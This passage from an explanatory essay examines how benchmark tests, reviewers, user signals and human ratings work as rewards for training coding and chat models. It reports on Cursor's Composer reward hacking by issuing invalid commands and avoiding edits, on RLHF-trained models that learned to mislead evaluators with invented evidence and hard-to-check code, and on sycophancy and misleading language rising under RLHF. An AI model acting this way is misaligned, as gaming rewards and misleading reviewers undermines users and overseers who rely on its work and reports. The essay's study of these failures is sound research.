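By this standard, 38.3 per cent of the tasks had unclear issues and 61.1 per cent had unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3 per cent of the sample because of these and other problems. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, including as many of the longer ones as possible.

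The best set-up using OpenAI's GPT-4o model solved 33.2 per cent of these tasks, compared with 16 per cent of those in the original benchmark. Some of the increase came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI found that success rates also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

The harshest-label rule also removes sound tasks. Suppose each reviewer wrongly gives a severe label to 10 per cent of them, independently of the other two. A sound task survives only if all three reviewers pass it, so the share lost is

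1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or about 27 per cent.

Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how often reviewers miss real faults. The table uses invented numbers to compare OpenAI's rule with a majority vote. The example assumes that 400 of 1,000 tasks are sound and 600 are faulty, and that each reviewer spots the problem in a faulty task 70 per cent of the time.

| Rule | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Faulty share of the final set |
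|---|---|---|---|
| One severe label removes a task | 292 of 400 | 16 of 600 | 5% |
| Two severe labels remove a task | 389 of 400 | 130 of 600 | 25% |

The strict rule makes sense for a benchmark with more raw tasks than it needs, though OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict. Losing sound tasks is more expensive in a training set. If a company pays to make every task and then discards 27 per cent of the sound ones, each remaining sound task costs about 37 per cent more.

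The calculation also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, and they may not. Three people who don't know a library well could all overlook the same hidden requirement, and adding reviewers helps only if they notice different things. If the three always gave the same label, the strict rule would lose only 10 per cent of the sound tasks, but it would keep 180 of the 600 faulty ones, leaving a third of the final set faulty.

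### What the audits of 2026 found

Scores on SWE-bench Verified became a standard way to advertise new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

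The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent), so at least 16 per cent of the full set of 500 had serious flaws. The three reviewers in 2024 may have missed the same kinds of flaws, or the engineers in 2026 may have applied a stricter standard. The published figures are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. One task, from a code-checking tool called pylint, asked the model to make a diagram generator read Python's type hints, which specify what kind of data a function expects. The tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentioned. A model could add the feature correctly but fail every test that depended on that name because it had called its function something else.

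If a laboratory trained a model on this task, the test could penalize correct solutions. Suppose the model writes eight working solutions, and only one happens to use the name "get_annotation". The average reward is 0.125. Under the formula that Olmo 3's developers used, the solution with that name has an advantage of +0.875 and each of the others has −0.125, so training makes seven correct solutions less likely. On the scikit-learn task, all eight attempts would probably fail, so the model would learn nothing and the laboratory would have wasted the computing.

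In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the description had left out. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the description given to the model covered only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.

Models that had seen the answers during training had an advantage on such tasks. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, required a setting, "edit_only", that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. When prompted, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of original fixes or task descriptions. A score on a flawed task can therefore reflect memory as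 well as programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories and say that people verified all of them. A web page of the same name from Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, describes the paid work in more detail. Professional engineers built the environments. Experts then rewrote the scattered notes in each repository as a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes including the names that a solution should use. People also checked whether the tests were relevant and gave consistent results. These steps should have prevented faults like the one in the pylint task.

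Many faults still got through. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited the 731 tasks that Scale had made public, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran tests, read the surrounding code and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. That review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4 per cent). In the second, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before seeing the automatic analysis. They judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent).

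The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The task description asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instruction would fail. Other tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, against 4.1 per cent in the agent review, the largest difference between the two reviews.

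The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so OpenAI may have missed some broken ones. But the engineers saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that judged 15 to 24 per cent of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower partly because a task with lenient tests is still solvable. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

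In these reviews, engineers had to judge whether a programmer could reasonably infer a missing requirement from the surrounding code, and OpenAI sent disagreements for further review. But an engineer who thinks a test is too narrow can support the claim by writing another working solution that fails it.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that anyone who publishes benchmark rankings should also publish audit results, requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A training set needs such a record at least as much, because its faults affect what the model learns.

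Another response is to tailor the tests to each solution instead of using one fixed set. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent writes these tests by following recipes designed by experts. The pylint feature could then pass under any function name. Engineers write the agent's instructions instead of the tests, and someone still has to check that the agent follows those instructions.

### Models that help the reviewers

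OpenAI's agent review of SWE-Bench Pro built on an older idea, using models to help people find mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, to read a programming question and a model's answer and comment on possible errors.

McAleese and colleagues compared the model with contractors from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each answer. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than the models did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know particular libraries, and some bugs were hard to find.

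The researchers also relied on the inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that a model had written, then explained the bug as if they had found it during a review. The researchers asked the contractor to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

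Inserting bugs deliberately gave raters something close to an answer key. An engineer who changes a sorting function so that it drops duplicates can easily tell which critique has found the fault. When contractors compared critiques of unaltered code, they agreed with each other less often, and critic models trained only on those comparisons performed much worse. Inserting known errors would be hard on a contested question, where experts disagree about which conclusions are wrong.

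On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63 per cent of cases. The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, people read the critique and reviewed the answer again. In 24 per cent of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received similarly low ratings. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, and its comments may have influenced the reviewers,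 so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the critiques helped. But it suggests that a single paid review missed many faults.

The experiment used short pieces of code, and the inserted bugs differed from those that models make naturally. The researchers did not test whether a coding model trained with this help would write better code. They also warned that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones, which more ratings would not cancel out.

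OpenAI has since used automated reviewers in its own software development. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems now produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, said that OpenAI's reviewer examined every internal pull request and that over 80 per cent of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer worked significantly better when it could read the whole repository than when it saw only the changed lines, perhaps because a change that looks correct by itself can break code elsewhere.

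A positive reaction shows that a developer liked a comment, not necessarily that the comment was right. In *On Assessing the Relevance of Code Reviews Authored by Generative Models* (2025), researchers had people rank reviews of code from Code Review, another Stack Exchange site. On average, they ranked ChatGPT's reviews above the human answers that askers had accepted. The researchers warned that fluent writing might influence such decisions more than the quality of the advice.

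The same Codex model writes and reviews code at OpenAI, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Trębacz also warned that developers could come to rely on the system too much and that models could learn to game its checks.

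## What does a passed test leave unchecked?

A set of unit tests can reject correct code, as many of the tests in OpenAI's audits did, or accept incorrect code. In training, the first error makes a model less likely to write correct code, and the second makes it more likely to write incorrect code.

Suppose the tests for a sorting function check that 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3 and that 2, 2, 1 comes back as 1, 2, 2. This Python function passes both:

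```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, key=str)
```

The instruction `key=str` makes Python compare the numbers as text, one character at a time. Single digits are still sorted correctly, but the function returns the list 10, 9 unchanged because the character "1" comes before "9". Suppose a model writes eight sorting functions, of which five are correct, two sort the numbers as text, and one crashes. Seven pass, so the average reward is 0.875. Under the formula that Olmo 3's developers used, the two wrong functions get the same advantage as the five correct ones, +0.125.

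The pylint test that required one particular function name made the opposite error, because it could reject a correct solution that used a different name. More tests catch more wrong code, but each extra detail they require may also exclude correct code.

### Code that passes and code that a project would accept

METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each one. The agent could not see the tests, and 38 per cent (give or take 19 points) of its attempts passed all of them.

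METR's researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged whether the project could merge it (add it to the official code) without substantial extra work. None of the 15 was ready. Only four had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests for the new code. Of those four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, two had other weaknesses such as being hard to read or maintain, and one did not do its main job correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four.

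One attempt added a function that cuts up text containing emoji. It gave the same results as the human version, but it was longer, made redundant checks and did not use an existing library function for part of the job. Another attempt added a function that applies an operation to every item in a list. The agent's version returned the list, whereas the human version returned nothing. The issue did not specify what the function should return, none of the six tests checked the return value, and METR's reviewer could not tell which version was right.

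The study had only four passing attempts, too few to show how often code that passes its tests is ready to merge. Both projects have unusually high standards, the agent was basic, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of open-source projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, that five models had written for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

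The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches already merged into the projects and accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR used this figure as the baseline, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

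Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, so the tests had accepted wrong code. Others broke something elsewhere in the software. The rest worked but had poor code quality, for instance because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

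The 68 per cent baseline shows that the maintainers' decisions are noisy too. All the human patches pass the automatic tests, but the maintainers would have sent back about a third of them. They rated about 85 per cent of these patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer is strict.

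The agents had one attempt each, while human contributors usually revise a patch after comments, so METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better.

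METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid patches. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found this error in only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many more tests that were too narrow, but it had picked tasks that its model often failed. METR's sample was small and not random, so the two results are compatible.

### What reviewers judge

A maintainer remains responsible for a change after merging it. Someone will have to understand the code in two years, and every feature adds maintenance work. Programs can check some of what maintainers care about, but usually only superficially.

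| What the maintainer judges | Example of a problem | What a program can check |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Code that works but is twice as long as it needs to be | Spacing, line length and some measures of complexity |
| Fit with the codebase | A new function that repeats one the library already has | Naming rules and some copied code |
| Documentation | An explanation that leaves out what happens to an empty list | Whether an explanation exists |
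| Security | A connection that trusts every certificate | Known patterns of insecure code |
| Whether anyone wanted the change | A feature outside the project's aims | Very little |

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) illustrates why the last row matters. It reports on 600 rejected pull requests that agents had written. In 23 per cent of cases, another pull request already made the same change, and in 4 per cent the maintainers did not want the feature. Problems in the code accounted for 22 per cent. The largest group had received no meaningful human review.

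On most of these points, a maintainer can offer only an opinion, like someone reviewing an essay. But maintainers have the authority to decide whether a feature is wanted in their own project, so asking them is the correct way to find out. Nobody has that kind of authority over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

Maintainers can write some of these opinions down in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark built this way by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects and defined what "mergeable" meant there, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the current version has 150 tasks and grades each patch with hidden tests and a rubric written by a maintainer. At 40 hours each, 150 tasks would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one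 person.

### Learning from what programmers keep

Companies that sell coding tools can collect judgements more cheaply by recording what their customers do. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company turns these choices into rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

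0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25 per cent, so training pushes the model to stay silent when the chance is lower. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Cursor says the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The higher rate therefore seems to have come mostly from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

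Pressing a key is a quick judgement, and a programmer could easily accept the function that sorts numbers as text. Not pressing it is even harder to interpret. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building a similar system with open software, the editor records a rejection if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

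What happens to the code later is more informative, because by then the programmer has had time to run it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that carries out longer tasks, on its users' responses. The company can release a new version as often as every five hours. According to Cursor's own figures from a comparison on live users, the newly trained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

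Training on real users also led to reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which its model, Composer, issued an invalid command, so those attempts were never penalised. Composer learned to issue invalid commands when a task was likely to go badly. Later, it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The engineers noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people who are trying to get work done complain, but this helps only with faults that users can see.

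A rejected pull request is often not evidence of bad code, so merge decisions are a less reliable signal than they seem, even though a maintainer has usually taken some responsibility for them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests from agents and found a visible technical failure in only 35.7 per cent. Another 31.2 per cent were rejected because of the project's workflow, and the remaining 33.1 per cent had no visible reason. In a different sample, *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9 per cent of rejections. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises several such studies, reports that reviewer engagement was the strongest correlate of acceptance in one of them. A developer who penalised the model for every rejection would therefore be training it partly on factors other than code quality,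 such as how busy the maintainers were.

### A critic trained on sparse feedback

Most work with a coding agent never receives even a merge decision. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, studied about 38,000 conversations between users and OpenHands, an open coding agent. They divided these into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request until the agent reported that it was finished. They could link only 6 per cent of the segments to a merge decision. For 4 per cent, they could calculate "code survival", the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged version.

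To learn from the other segments, the researchers drew up a checklist of 24 features. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests, and others describe the user's reply, such as a correction or frustration. OpenAI's o3 model filled in the checklist for every segment without seeing the outcome. The researchers then trained a small model, called a critic, to predict both the checklist answers and the chance of success.

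Wang and colleagues measured critics by how often they ranked a success above a failure, where guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks, with test results as the measure of success, scored 0.48 on merge decisions and 0.45 on code survival. The best critic trained on real use scored 0.69. They conclude that passing tests and satisfying users are different things, and METR's results support that. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The benchmark-trained critic may have been a bad critic, since it was also worse than chance at choosing among eight attempts at benchmark tasks.

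The researchers also prefer survival to merge decisions as a training signal, citing scores of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merge decisions from critics trained with the checklist. Without the checklist, the scores were 0.65 and 0.64, so the advantage depends heavily on how they trained the critic. Even at 0.69, the critic ranks many successes below failures.

The critic was more useful for picking the best of several attempts. On 148 benchmark tasks where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, picking an attempt at random solved 57.9 per cent of the tasks, and using the critic's pick solved 73.8 per cent. The critic made little difference when used to select training data. Fine-tuning a coding model on segments the critic had chosen raised the number of tasks it solved from 233 to 239 out of 500, a gain small enough to be luck. Fine-tuning instead on segments whose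 code people had kept in full raised the number to 252.

### Judging code without running it

Testing a program is sometimes impractical because good tests are scarce, or because the program needs a particular machine, a database or hours of setup to run. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, investigated whether a model can learn to predict the test result instead. They collected solutions to programming-contest problems, ran them to find out which passed, and trained models to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five by reading the code alone.

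Guessing would be right 32 per cent of the time. The best model, with 14 billion weights, was right 88 per cent of the time when the wrong programs failed more than half of their tests. It was still right 84 per cent of the time on programs written by stronger models than those whose programs it had trained on. But when the wrong programs passed 70 to 90 per cent of their tests, it was right only 67 per cent of the time. Human reviewers are also most likely to miss the faults in nearly correct programs, so the model is least reliable where its help would be most valuable.

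Writing out long reasoning before answering helped the largest model most. Small models depended more on learning from their own fresh attempts during training. For the largest model, training on a fixed set of preference pairs took about a fifth as much compute and came within 7 points of the best average accuracy.

The researchers also had their models choose among 16 solutions to each of 1,055 new contest problems. A random choice was correct for 15.6 per cent of the problems, the best model's choice for 24.8 per cent, and a choice based on running the code for 26.2 per cent. The best model achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain from running the code just by reading it. But these programs are short and self-contained, and Venkatkrishna and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be most useful for software that is hard to run, on which they did not test it. They also needed test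 results to train the model. If the tests had missed the error in the function that sorts numbers as text, the model would have learned to classify that function as correct.

### Disputes that can be settled

Coding keeps an important advantage even though its tests are incomplete. People who disagree about whether the text-sorting function is wrong can each run it on 10 and 9 and see the result. A programmer can then add that list to the tests, so every later attempt has to handle it and no reviewer needs to spot the fault again. Programmers can fix tests that are too strict in a similar way.

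Running code does not always settle what it should do. In METR's example, anyone can confirm that one function returns the list and the other returns nothing, but a maintainer still has to choose between them. A test can then enforce that choice, but it can't settle whether code is too hard to read. The next reviewer may disagree with such a complaint, much as METR's maintainers disagreed with a third of the patches their own projects had merged.

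A fault also goes unrepaired until somebody notices it. A program that accepts every certificate can work for years without anyone complaining, and a model that learned from it will keep writing such code until someone corrects the tests and retrains the model.

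## What do human ratings reward when there is no test?

Unlike a programmer, who can add a test for a bug, someone who finds a fault in an answer about the minimum wage can only rate the answer lower and hope that other raters do the same. The usual way to train on such ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It is one of the fullest accounts from a commercial laboratory, though it is now old. OpenAI used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for fine-tuning and then ranked four to nine answers to each request. Ranking nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, one for every two answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs and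 used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

### From a split vote to a score

A reward model gives each answer one number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is the logistic function of the score difference. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, and adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

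Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters prefer A, the best fit is the difference at which the formula gives exactly p:

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

When 95 out of 100 raters prefer A, the difference in reward is ln(95/5), or about 2.94. When 60 do, it is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A real reward model only approximates these values because the same weights have to score answers to thousands of other questions.

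Suppose 100 economists compare two answers about raising the minimum wage. Answer A is that employment will fall, answer B is that the effect depends on the size of the rise, and 60 of the economists choose A. All 100 may lean towards A because it is clearer, with each likely to choose it six times out of ten. Or 60 may be convinced that A is right, and the other 40 just as sure about B. The fitted difference between the two answers' scores is 0.41 in both cases.

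Asking each economist the same question twice would help show whether they hold firm views or only lean slightly one way. Those with firm views would always repeat their choice, while those with a slight lean would repeat it only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A single round of preference pairs does not contain that information. Measuring how often the economists agree with each other would not help either, because two of them picked at random make the same choice about 52 per cent of the time in both cases.

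The score also depends on which economists the company hires. If the next 100 come from departments where B is more popular, and only 40 choose A, the difference becomes −0.41 and the preferred answer switches to B, even though no economist has changed their mind.

Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow majority into a nearly uniform answer. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its fine-tuned version:

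r − β log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

With this objective, the ideal model multiplies the old odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the fine-tuned model was equally likely to write either answer. If β is 1, the trained model writes A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it writes A about 98 per cent of the time. These values of β are invented, and real training may stop well short of the ideal, but a weaker penalty makes the model write the majority's answer more often.

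Adding a third answer can change which of two answers scores higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when people judge answers for different, unrecorded reasons, standard preference learning combines their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 economists rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A, where C predicts no fall in employment. Then A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, even though 60 per cent of the economists prefer A to B.

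The 60 raters in the majority could make A win by falsely claiming to like B least. B would drop to 80 points and C would rise to 100, leaving A ahead with 120. The paper concludes more generally that raters who want to influence a model have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### How often raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues called their raters' agreement quite high, and noted that researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project had agreed 73 per cent of the time. Their reward models, when trained on some of the raters, predicted those raters' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and other raters' choices 69.6 per cent of the time.

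More recent datasets report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. They use a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents over 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Kappa was 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests.

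These figures look much better than InstructGPT's, but the researchers calculated them after removing much of the disagreement. For each task, three to five raters scored the comparison from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the task if even those were more than two points apart.

Suppose five economists compare two answers and give ratings of −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3. The closest three are 2, 2 and 3, which average 2.33 and round to 2. The dataset then records that the second answer is better, with hardly any disagreement, and leaves out the two economists who firmly preferred the first. If only four economists give ratings, and those are −2, −2, 2 and 2, no three are close enough and the whole task is dropped. We therefore can't conclude from the high kappa that specialists agree about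 difficult questions, or that programmers agree more than other raters do.

This filtering substantially raised agreement between raters in an earlier Nvidia dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw ratings. Keeping the closest three ratings for each task and dropping the most disputed tasks, about 10 per cent of the total, raised it to 0.843. Leaving out another 22 per cent, where the average rating rounded to zero, raised it to 0.878.

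*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the ratings that such filters remove. It used HelpSteer2, which the Nvidia team had built from similar requests, and MultiPref, a set of 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference.

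The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length contributed to 38 per cent of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44 per cent in the HelpSteer2 sample, and unclear requests contributed to about a fifth in both. Errors in an answer, which one rater might catch and another miss, contributed to 14 and 24 per cent, respectively. The samples were small, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa was just under 0.6). Still, most of the disagreements seem to have come from differences in taste or interpretation rather than carelessness.

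Some ratings may not express a stable view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. In data on harmful content, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The mix of raters can therefore reverse a label, though these raters were removed for being unreliable rather than for holding opposing views.

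### What raters reward besides being right

Raters can also agree for bad reasons. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another to mark specific errors in the same answers. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and claims that contradicted the material in the request lowered it much less.

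The researchers then varied the tone by telling models to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. They hid these instructions from the online raters. To estimate how many errors the answers contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

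Confident answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that confidence raised the scores, since good answers may simply sound more confident. The researchers' own checks are also an imperfect standard, because they knew what they hoped to find. But the finding on cautious answers is hard to explain unless tone affected people's judgement of the facts. An honest answer about the minimum wage often has to sound uncertain, so this bias would lower its score.

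Forum voters tended to favour longer answers, but better instructions may weaken this preference. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness had a correlation of only 0.06 with verbosity, compared with 0.94 with correctness.

This seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues' finding that facts count for little, possibly because the same person gave all five scores and a rater who liked an answer may have assumed it was correct. Hosking and colleagues saw something similar when they showed raters an answer written for a different request. The raters marked it down for factual errors, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

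Raters may also reward agreement with the user. If a user writes that a higher minimum wage obviously destroys jobs and asks for an explanation, an answer that explains why may seem more helpful than one that questions the premise. InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data. When they evaluated the finished model, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about.

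*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how raters' preference for agreement can pass into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. The earlier arithmetic shows that if only 60 per cent of raters chose the agreeable answer, a model trained with a weak penalty could learn to agree nearly every time.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers earned the top rating. In a set of shopping conversations, the model also made more unverified claims, used more vague wording and empty rhetoric, and more often made literally true statements that left a false impression.

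### Learning to look right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where a model gets better at convincing people without getting better at the task, a change that developers would find harder to notice than longer answers. They used tasks with known answers so that they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model based either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on votes from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

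In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests of their own. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded the language model for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests (34 on average). They based this on a pilot in which people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in how often people approved answers | People's verdicts that were wrong, before and after training | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
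|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were correct about as often as before. On the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented evidence that people found more convincing. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the students' tests despite being wrong. In one example, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the first test a student tried. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less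 effort.

When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded actual correctness, which for code meant running the other tests, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

The reading results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that it had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in an estimated 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward little except how convincing an answer sounded, and training could teach the model little else.

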